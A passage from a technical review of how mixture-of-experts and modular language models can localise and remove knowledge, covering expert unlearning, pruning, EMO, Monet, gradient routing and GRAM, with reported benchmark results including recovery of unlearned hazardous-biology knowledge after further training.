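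Calibration mattered more when Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained to forget the text of the Harry Potter books but keep related facts from a fan encyclopedia. The score for the related facts was 55.2 without reweighting and 66.0 with it. The original model scored 62.5, so the training had also taught it some of those facts.

Studies have reached different conclusions about how many experts to retrain. Zhuang and colleagues found that retraining one worked best, and that retraining six across different layers reduced MMLU accuracy to 25.7%. But TRACE, which retrains several experts, preserved more general ability than SEUF in Xie and colleagues' comparison. Routing may be part of the explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, updating all experts instead of one lowered MMLU accuracy from 58% to 47% when the router was only loosely anchored, but raised it from 60% to 65% under their stricter constraint.

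### What expert pruning shows

Expert pruning deletes experts to save memory. Developers run sample text through the model, score each expert, and remove the lowest-scoring ones in each layer. One common score multiplies the expert's gate weight by the length of its output vector, averaged over the tokens on which the expert runs. *UMoE* (2026) uses this score to choose experts for a domain. When the sample text comes from a single domain, the result shows how much of the model is unnecessary for that domain.

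Pruning often removes half of the routed experts. *OMP-MoE* (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, using sample text to choose which ones. With mathematical text as the sample, the pruned model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.1% for the full model. With code as the sample, the pruned model solved 89.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 93.3% for the full model.

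In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) also measured what such a model loses on other tasks. When they removed half of OLMoE's experts using GSM8K problems as the sample, the model's GSM8K score fell from 45.5% to 44.3%. Its average on nine multiple-choice tests fell from 66.8% to 54.0%, where guessing scores about 40.5%.

The loss may come largely from halving the model, whichever half remains, rather than from selectively removing knowledge outside mathematics. When Ali and colleagues chose the experts using general web text instead, the average on the same nine tests was even lower, at 51.5%.

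### Sufficient experts and necessary experts

A set of experts is sufficient for a task if the model can do the task with only those experts. It is necessary if the model can't do the task without them. Pruning studies mainly test sufficiency, because pruning is meant to produce a smaller model that still works. Deleting experts to remove knowledge works only if those experts are necessary for the tasks that depend on that knowledge.

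Suppose a model can do arithmetic with either expert A or expert B, but needs expert C for any text that contains numbers. A and C together are sufficient for arithmetic. Deleting only A would leave arithmetic intact because the model could still use B, while deleting C would remove arithmetic along with the ability to read dates and prices. So a set of experts can be sufficient for a task but useless as a target for deletion. The same limit applies to subset tests on EMO, a model that learns to separate its experts without labels.

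Experts like C appear to be common. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) selected the eight best experts per layer for each of several domains. On average, 4.33 experts were on every domain's list, and only 2.83 were on exactly one. Deleting the eight chosen for mathematics would therefore also remove experts that rank highly for code and ordinary prose.

One of Ali and colleagues' results comes closer to a test of necessity. Deleting the quarter of OLMoE's experts that mattered least for general text cut its GSM8K accuracy from 45.5% to 2.4%, while the multiple-choice average fell only to 61.2%. Deleting a quarter chosen using GSM8K problems instead left accuracy at 46.3%. The number of deleted experts therefore doesn't explain the drop, and the first deletion must have removed something OLMoE needs for these problems.

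The same deletion also left OLMoE unable to solve any HumanEval problem, and many of the pruned models' programs weren't valid Python. The deleted experts may therefore have mattered for long, exact answers in general, rather than for mathematics in particular. Multiple-choice tests don't require such answers. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the corresponding deletion reduced GSM8K accuracy only from 37.5% to 24.6%.

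### Moving knowledge into new experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the experts most specific to hazardous text would severely damage a model's general ability. Its method, REX, instead scales down those experts and adds eight new experts to each layer as copies of them. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the original experts and runs with the new ones disabled. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU, an unlearning method, to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

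On Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%, and MMLU accuracy was almost identical in the two cases. This is good evidence that the deletion was selective. But 64.3% is still far above guessing, so a large part of the knowledge had stayed outside the new experts. Applying RMU then lowered accuracy to 29.6%.

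The full procedure also costs some general ability. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, biology accuracy fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and MMLU accuracy from 82.4% to 77.2%.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Zhuang and colleagues tried to recover forgotten facts with adversarial prompts and failed, but they didn't try further training. Zhu and colleagues used altered routing and reworded prompts, and Xie and colleagues' main results cover only the model straight after unlearning. These studies therefore don't show whether retraining selected experts has a lasting effect.

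Jin and colleagues trained their models further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, leaving out the life-science portions. The table compares REX with RMU by percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Original | REX, before and after further training | RMU, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 |
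| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 |

The further training almost eliminated RMU's effect in two of the three models, even though it wasn't meant to restore the knowledge. REX kept much more of its effect, but Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before this training and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb updates related to the hazardous topic. Someone who downloaded the public model would train it without them. The figures therefore show that a developer's own later training needn't undo the removal, but they don't show that an outsider couldn't undo it.

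Work on dense models gives strong reasons to expect unlearned knowledge to be recoverable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a protocol that helps distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. The researchers unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on 80% of them, and test it on the other 20%. They choose the two groups to share as little information as possible, so a large gain on the facts left out of retraining suggests that the model had kept them.

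*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that training on a few samples from the forget set, or on related text, fully restored the forgotten knowledge. Training on samples from one WMDP domain also restored knowledge from the other. A model can hardly learn biology from cybersecurity text, so unlearning must have blocked access to knowledge that was still there.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on unrelated text restores removed knowledge. It restored nothing in *Beyond Forgetting*, but *BLUR* (2025) describes models that regained some biosecurity knowledge after training on harmless general-purpose data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text that did not overlap with the target could restore forgotten content. The amount and form of the text may explain the difference.

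How much a model seems to forget at first does not reliably predict how long the forgetting will last. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before retraining tended to allow the most recovery after it. Recovery tests can also mislead. One model in the study regained 16.5 points on the target questions after retraining, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, because unlearning had broken the model and retraining partly repaired it. A recovery test on a model with deleted or retrained experts therefore needs to track general ability too. Comparison with a model that never learned the material is more practical for methods that separate knowledge during pretraining, such as GRAM, whose developers ran their own recovery test.

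## Training experts to separate without labels

Removing knowledge expert by expert is hard partly because ordinary training does not encourage experts to separate by subject. A developer could encourage this by sorting the training text by subject and assigning each expert a share. Several designs encourage separation without that sorting by changing the training objective or the architecture. The division of knowledge among experts then emerges during training.

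### Rewarding a clean division

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, wanted a model whose experts a developer could add or delete as needed. They divided attention as well as the feed-forward networks into experts, and replaced the usual balancing penalty with one based on entropy, a measure of how even a set of probabilities is:

$$L_{\text{MI}} = -H(m) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} H(m \mid x)$$

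$H(m)$ is the entropy of the experts' average use over a batch of tokens $X$, and $H(m \mid x)$ is the entropy of the router's probabilities for one token. Reducing the loss makes average use more even across experts and concentrates the router's probabilities for each token on fewer experts.

But the loss doesn't determine which tokens are grouped together. Suppose a layer has two experts, and half the tokens come from mathematics and half from poetry. If the router sends all the mathematics to one expert and all the poetry to the other, the loss is −ln 2, or about −0.69, which is the lowest possible value. The loss is also −0.69 if the router sends very common words to one expert and rarer words to the other, provided each group makes up half the tokens.

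To fit the model to one task, Shen and colleagues fine-tune it with a penalty on $H(m)$, so that it relies mainly on a few experts, and then delete the experts that the task rarely uses. They compared ModuleFormer only with dense models. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, later tried to reproduce ModuleFormer's advantage and found that it did no better than a standard mixture-of-experts model. It also became much worse when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts, which they say is consistent with ModuleFormer's published results. This may be partly because the loss doesn't take topic into account.

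### A shared pool of experts for each document

EMO, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in May 2026, uses document boundaries to indicate which tokens belong together. Ai2's announcement, *EMO* (2026), presents the model mainly as a way to run only the experts a task needs.

The tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them share a pool of experts during training. In each layer, the router first computes its usual probabilities $p_t$ for each of the document's $T$ tokens. The pool $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average probability:

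$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and picks each token's experts from the pool:

$$q_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{s_t} \;\text{ for experts in the pool}, \qquad q_t(i) = 0 \;\text{ for the rest}$$

Here $s_t$ is the sum of the token's original probabilities over the pool.

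The table shows an invented medical document of three tokens passing through a layer that has four experts and runs one for each token. The pool size is two.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Choice without a pool | Choice with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "patient" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| "dose" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| comma | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
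| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.23 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The comma would normally go to expert 4, which might handle punctuation in every kind of text. Because expert 4 is outside the pool, the comma has to go to expert 2, whose rescaled probability is 0.75. The experts in a medical pool therefore have to learn punctuation as well as medicine. That helps the group work on its own, but different groups probably also learn the same basic skills, except where the shared expert handles them.

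Load balancing can work against this, because balancing over only a few documents spreads each document's tokens over many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that this conflict made training unstable, and solved the problem by counting expert use across all the devices training the model.

Training with a fixed pool size also hurt performance when the model used all its experts. A model trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when it ran with 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6% with all 128. EMO therefore draws a random pool size for each document, from eight experts to all 127 routed ones. In the same comparison, this raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128. Only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer, so the constraint is often loose.

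### Running EMO with an eighth of its experts

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. Both models have 14 billion parameters, with 1 billion active for each token. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly higher than the standard model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests. They describe the two models as matching, but shorter training runs gave the same pattern, so the pools probably lower performance slightly.

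The difference was much larger when the models ran with fewer experts. For each subject, the researchers ranked the experts by their average router probability on sample questions and kept only the highest-ranked ones in each layer. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. On MMLU, a 15-point loss leaves the standard model barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

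When experts were chosen at random, performance soon fell to the level of guessing as the sets got smaller, so it matters which experts remain. A single prompt containing a few solved questions was enough to choose a good set.

A developer may not need to train a new model from scratch. The researchers also took the standard model after it had trained on 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only for the final 50 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU.

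| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools in the final phase only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With a quarter of its experts, the converted model lost 3.5 points, the standard model lost about 10, and EMO lost 1.4. So about 5% of the training was enough for much of the benefit at that size, which matters for the many models already trained.

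In another preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned a set of 32 experts on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but still performed worse than the fine-tuned set alone. This suggests that a developer could update one group of experts without retraining the others, but the researchers left a proper test for later.

### From grammatical to topical clusters

To see how the experts had divided the work, Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens into 32 clusters by their router probabilities. They then used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to write a short description of each cluster.

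In the standard model, the clusters were grammatical, such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names, and each document's tokens were scattered over many of them. EMO's clusters had descriptions such as health and wellness, news reporting, and US politics and elections, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same one. The first tokens of documents formed a separate cluster because the model had no context for them. From the second token, the routing usually settled into a pattern that lasted for the rest of the document.

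The researchers then compared average expert use on 20 million web documents that another project had sorted into 24 domains. In the standard model, most pairs of domains had a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO, most were below 0.4, especially in later layers. In both models, expert use in the early layers varied little by domain.

EMO's training pushes tokens from the same document towards the same experts, so some clustering by document was expected. It is more informative that different documents on the same subject also came to use similar experts, although nothing in the training identified their subject. The early layers are a problem for control because, if their experts serve every subject, a developer can't remove one subject there without affecting the others.

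### The proposal to exclude a topic

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could use these groups to control what a model does. An app for children could run without the experts associated with gambling, spam or adult content. A provider could make biomedical experts available only to some users, because the same knowledge can be valuable or dangerous. The paper presents this as a possible alternative to filtering the training data.

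In every experiment with fewer experts, the researchers kept the experts for a subject and tested the model on that subject. This shows that those experts are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. To test whether they are necessary, the researchers would have had to delete the experts for a subject such as medicine, then measure the model on both medicine and everything else. It is unclear whether anyone else has done this.

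Deleting a subject's experts would probably isolate that subject less cleanly than the subset tests suggest. The MMLU experiments covered 16 subject categories. Keeping 16 experts for each category fills 256 places, but a layer has only 128 experts, so the sets must overlap, and deleting one subject's set would remove experts that other subjects use.

Random pool sizes could also make removal less complete. When a medical document gets a large pool, its tokens can train dozens of experts beyond the ones ranked highest for medicine. If a developer deleted the top 16 experts, these lower-ranked ones would remain, along with attention and the shared expert.

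One result suggests that the discarded experts are useful. MMLU has a miscellaneous category called "other", which the researchers left out of their averages because it isn't a specific subject. EMO's small sets of experts did worse on these questions than small models trained from scratch, although they matched or beat those models on specific subjects. Questions on mixed subjects apparently need experts from many groups. This is indirect evidence of localisation, but it doesn't show how much of its ability in a subject the model would keep without that subject's own group of experts.

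### Monet's quarter of a million experts per layer

EMO makes groups of experts coherent. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make each expert so narrow that it would deal with one concept. Monet has 262,144 experts in each layer, and it builds them from interchangeable parts because storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory.

In the simpler of its two versions, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves of an expert. Expert $(i, j)$ combines first half $i$ with second half $j$:

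$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i^1) + b_j^2$$

One version of Monet pairs two sets of 512 half-experts to make 262,144 experts, but the number of parameters grows only with the 1,024 halves. The other version splits each expert lengthwise, and it performed better. Two penalties work much like the two terms in ModuleFormer's loss. One spreads use evenly over the parts, and the other concentrates the router's weight on fewer of them for each input. The best Monet models scored 0.6 to 1 point below dense models of similar size, averaged over eight standard tests without worked examples.

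In this construction, each half belongs to 512 different experts, so removing one expert blocks that pairing but leaves both halves in the model. Someone with the weights could therefore re-enable the pairing.

Park and colleagues labelled an expert as a biology expert if the router assigned it at least twice as much probability on biology questions as on questions about any other subject. They did this for 14 subjects in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and about a third of the experts qualified for some subject. They then removed each subject's experts in turn, and did something similar in OLMoE and a dense model. The table shows their MMLU results in percentage points, averaged over the 14 subjects.

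| Model | Removed for each subject | Change in that subject | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Experts specialised in the subject | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | Experts most active on the subject | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense model | Neurons specialised in the subject | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Removing experts was clearly most selective in Monet. No experts in OLMoE met the two-to-one rule, so the researchers used a looser one, and OLMoE's results aren't directly comparable with the others.

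The model lost little knowledge, partly because it had little to begin with. Its accuracy in biology fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, which is about 30% of its margin over guessing. Chemistry fell to the level of guessing, but from only 29.6%. Mathematics started at 25.3%, already close to guessing, so its drop of 3 points can't reflect much lost knowledge. The engineering score fell by 4.1 points, or six of 145 questions.

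The results were much stronger in a version of Monet trained on code. Park and colleagues removed the experts for each of six programming languages in turn and measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Average change in the other five (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | −1.8 |
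| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | −1.1 |

Removing under 4% of the experts almost eliminated Python, with little effect on the other languages. JavaScript lost the most experts, about 11%, but fell the least, so the number removed doesn't explain the effect.

Without its Python experts, the model may have lost the ability to continue in Python rather than its understanding of the problems. When asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, it began a C-style program, and in another case it wrote commands for starting a web server. Similarly, barring late French experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped it answering in French without making its mathematics worse. Testing whether the model without Python experts could still explain or translate Python code would help to show which ability it had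 lost.

Toxicity is closer to the behaviours a developer might want to control, because it can occur in text on any subject. Park and colleagues calculated how strongly the router's use of each expert correlated with toxicity, and removed the experts whose correlation was above a chosen threshold. The model then continued each of about 1,200 difficult prompts 25 times.

With all experts in place, 93% of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 77% without changing the average score on eight general tests. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56% and lowered the general score by 1.1 points. On a second set of prompts, about hate speech, removing 15% of the experts reduced the toxicity score from 0.64 to 0.43 and lowered the general score by 2.3 points.

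The intervention made toxic text less common, but more than half of the toxic prompts still produced some. One possible reason is that some experts respond to specific words. Among the examples Park and colleagues show, one expert responds to "idiot", another to "damn" and a third to swear words with letters replaced by symbols. Removing words like these needn't remove hostility, which a writer can express in polite language. A fourth expert in the same group responds to diseases and infections, so removing it could affect harmless medical text in ways that a general test score might not reveal.

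### Multilinear experts

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, also used many small experts built from shared parts, mainly in image models. Their layer stores a set of $R$ simple components, and each expert is a different mixture of them:

$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{rn}\,a_r b_r^{\top}$$

$W_n$ is the weight matrix of expert $n$. All experts share the vectors $a_r$ and $b_r$, and only the mixing numbers $c_{rn}$ are specific to expert $n$. A small language model with 256 experts per layer needs 57 million parameters for its experts, compared with 14.5 billion if each expert were separate. As in Monet, deleting an expert leaves the shared components in place.

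Their best evidence comes from switching off one expert at a time in image classifiers with 1,000 classes. As they raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,024, removing an expert came closer, on average, to affecting just one class. This average excludes experts whose removal didn't change accuracy on any class.

Oldfield and colleagues also used experts to correct a bias without retraining. A classifier of celebrity photographs often failed to recognise that blond men had blond hair. They found the combination of experts that usually ran on such photographs and raised the "blond" score whenever that combination ran. Accuracy for blond men rose from 41% to 85%, while overall accuracy on the attribute fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. The correction was fairly selective, but finding the combination required photographs with the right labels.

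The evidence for language models is much weaker. In a small model with 2,048 experts per layer, Oldfield and colleagues steered text towards subjects such as the weather and police violence. They chose the four experts in these examples by hand, and acknowledge that many others don't steer the text in an interpretable way. The method also adds a vector to the hidden state before the layer runs, so it is closer to applying a steering vector than to selecting an expert.

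### What the developer gives up by not choosing the division

The main gain is that the developer doesn't have to label the training data or decide in advance which subjects matter. Labelling a trillion tokens is expensive, many documents fit no single category, and a fixed list of domains can't cover every later use. EMO's groups include some that a developer might not have thought to list, and its subset tests show that the developer can choose the size of a group after training. EMO also lost little general ability.

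Without labels, the developer cannot choose in advance which experts will handle a behaviour and has to find them after training. This is a minor inconvenience for ordinary subjects, since EMO needed only a few examples to find the relevant experts, but there may be no examples of a behaviour that the model rarely shows.

The boundaries between experts also depend on the training signal, which may not produce the boundaries the developer needs. EMO's signal can separate things that tend to occur in different documents, such as medicine and film reviews, but has little power to separate things that occur in the same documents. For example, a paper on how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack, and all its tokens share one pool of experts. Deceptive and honest statements can also occur in the same document.

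These objectives also do not penalise a model for storing the same knowledge in several places. An expert that mostly handles news can learn some virology from news reports without increasing any of the losses. A developer who needs to be able to remove particular knowledge therefore has to train the model for that explicitly, which requires at least some labels.

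## Assigning knowledge to chosen modules during pretraining

A developer with labelled training text could leave out the unwanted part, which is called data filtering. Researchers treat filtering as the benchmark for removal because a model that never saw the material has no knowledge of it to recover. But filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a published classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text. Only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data. A less cautious filter would discard less data but miss more hazardous text, which the model would then learn from.

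Filtering also produces only one model per training run. A company that wanted to offer virology to vetted biologists, computer security to vetted engineers and neither to the public would have to train three models. If one run could put each subject in its own removable module, the company could train one model and switch modules on or off for each group.

### One expert for each domain

The most direct approach is to use a text's label to select its expert. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), each layer has one expert per domain, so the developer knows before training which expert will process each domain's text. The developer can add an expert for a new domain, combine several for text that fits no existing domain, or remove one to restrict the model's use of its domain. But text from every domain trains the same attention layers, so removing an expert leaves behind some of what the model learned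 from that domain.

Branch-Train-MiX, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, trains copies of one starting model separately on different domains. It then combines their feed-forward networks as the experts of a single model, averages the other parameters, and trains the result with a learned router. During that last stage, the router can send mathematics to the expert that began as the coding model, so the initial assignment of domains to experts isn't fixed.

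*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model without that joint training. Each data owner trains an expert on private data, and the combined model can run with or without any of these experts. Adding them to an expert trained on public data improved results by a relative 41% on average. Since no other part of the model trains on an owner's data, removing the owner's expert removes everything the model learned from that data, though the model may still know facts that also appear in the public data. The method therefore suits an owner who wants to withdraw a licence better than a developer who wants a model to know nothing about a hazardous subject.

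### Choosing which parameters learn from a text

Domain-labelled experts control which parameters run on a text. Gradient routing controls which parameters learn from it. Training normally calculates a gradient for every parameter, which measures how a small change to that parameter would affect the error, and then adjusts them all. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed masking the gradients differently for different texts. In its simplest form, the update is:

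$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $L(x)$ for the error on text $x$. The mask $m(x)$ holds one number per parameter. If the number is 1, the parameter learns as usual, and if it is 0, the parameter still contributes to the prediction but doesn't change.

Suppose a model has two parameters, one general and one removable, and predicts a number by adding them. They start at 0.5 and 0.1, and the correct answer for a labelled virology example is 1, so the prediction of 0.6 is 0.4 too low. If the error is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \text{prediction})^2$ and the step size is 0.5, one step of ordinary training raises each parameter by 0.2. Gradient routing updates only the removable parameter on this example.

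| | General parameter | Removable parameter | Prediction | Prediction after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary training, one step | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Gradient routing, one step | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Gradient routing, many steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training divides the learning between the two parameters, so deleting one removes only half of what was learned. Gradient routing needs more steps here, but the virology example never changes the general parameter, which remains after the other is deleted.

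### How unlabelled text can end up in the right place

The same worked example shows why gradient routing might tolerate missing labels. Suppose an unlabelled virology example, also with the answer 1, comes after the last row of the table. Both parameters can now learn, but the prediction already has no error, so the general parameter stays at 0.5. If that example had come at the start, the general parameter would have risen to 0.7.

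Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled text creates useful features in the removable part of the network. Those features also help to predict related unlabelled text, so training is less likely to create them in the rest of the network. Absorption requires the removable part to run on unlabelled text, so it can't happen in DEMix, which sends unlabelled text to the general expert.

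One experiment in "Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" used a model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to the first number in the hidden state across 13 layers. After training, that number was most closely associated with "California", but also with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which had not been routed. Adding a value to that number made the model write about California.

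They then tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a model with 28 million parameters. They added neurons, routed parts of the labelled forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. In some runs they left some forest stories unlabelled and treated them as ordinary text. Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

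DEMix did badly in the same test. Unless every forest story had a label, removing the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. The general expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories, so it predicted even forest stories better than the forest expert did.

Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of their largest language model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology documents but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion itself wasn't selective. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two virology documents to test whether it would recover the knowledge. The error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with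 0.03 on web text. This is some evidence of lasting removal, but much weaker than the initial rise of 1.69 might suggest.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. The earlier version masked the signals that pass backwards between layers, which changed how parameters it wasn't meant to affect learned, and still let hazardous text update some general parameters. The new version calculates all the gradients normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero. It also switches off the removable parameters for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

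| Text | Removable parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Run and learn | Run but don't learn |
| Labelled as not biology | Switched off | Run and learn |
| Unlabelled | Run and learn | Run and learn |

The experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The experiment compared masking with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter left out articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The weak filter still left in a good deal of biology, since an article on a drug or a famous naturalist may contain some without having that label.

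The table shows how much less training an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same prediction error. A figure of 95% means the ordinary model would need 5% of its full training.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, and much less knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. But the weak filter already removed nearly all the biology knowledge that this measure can detect, with far less damage to related subjects. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might have been practical here. Their stronger evidence is that, at any given level of general or related knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. The filtered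 models gained general knowledge because they received the same amount of training on fewer subjects.

To test durability, they fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles hidden states, took 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and masked models took 350. Part of masking's result comes from the masked model's slightly weaker general ability. Compared with filtered models of equal general ability, the masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one, and its error fell faster at the beginning. Even so, the comparison with RMU is strong evidence that keeping knowledge separate from the start lasts longer than removing it afterwards.

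A separate test measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the parameters that are kept. The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, assigned Spanish to the removable part, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less than smaller ones. With masking off, Spanish text changed the removable parameters much more than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. However, both languages changed the general parameters by similar amounts, so absorption may not be the whole explanation.

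The masked model was also meant to know biology before deletion, but it had learned the subject poorly, because biology text could update only the small removable part. An ordinary model would have matched it with only 15% of the training. Enlarging the removable part and letting biology text also update some shared parameters raised that figure to 70%, but the model then retained more biology after deletion than the filtered models did. A developer who only wants a safe public model may not mind poor biology knowledge before deletion, but one who also wants to serve biologists has to accept that some biology will remain in the public model.

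### A core with a module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to provide several usable versions from a single training run. Each layer keeps an ordinary feed-forward network, the core, which always runs. Beside it are smaller networks, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is:

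$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the core, so $m_1$ is always 1. Each other $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

In GRAM, the text's label determines the module during training, and the provider chooses it when the model runs. GRAM has no learned router and does not select modules token by token. Its results therefore support the idea of assigning knowledge to removable modules, but they don't show that the experts in a standard mixture-of-experts model can serve the same purpose.

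On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core, which here includes the attention layers, learns from it only with a set probability. On a batch of general text, the core always learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, which trains the core to work with and without modules. The main experiment used four modules. The core learned from a virology batch with probability 0.5, and a module ran on a general batch with probability 0.2.

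| 100 batches of | Batches that update the core | Batches that update the virology module | Batches that update each other module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | about 50 | 100 | 0 |
| General text | 100 | about 5 | about 5 |

The core thus learns from about half of the virology batches, so the separation is deliberately incomplete.

### Measuring removal in units of training

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same prediction error. They fit a curve $L(s)$ to the ordinary model's error after $s$ training steps, then use it in reverse to convert an error into a number of steps:

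$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{error of the tested model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final error of the ordinary model})}$$

Suppose the curve for virology is $L(s) = 10\,s^{-0.1}$, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final error is 3.98. A model without its virology module has an error of 4.27, which the ordinary model reached after about 5,000 steps. An error only 7% higher therefore lowers the compute ratio from 1 to 0.5.

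Predicting a virology paper mostly requires ordinary English and general science, so even a model never trained on one would score well above zero. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned half of virology. For a removed subject, the ratio is best compared with the filtered model's.

### Removing topics from children's stories

The first test used about 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules and treated the rest as general text. The models had about 26 million parameters. The table shows average compute ratios. The last column gives the ratios for removed topics after fine-tuning on 128 passages from each topic.

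| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
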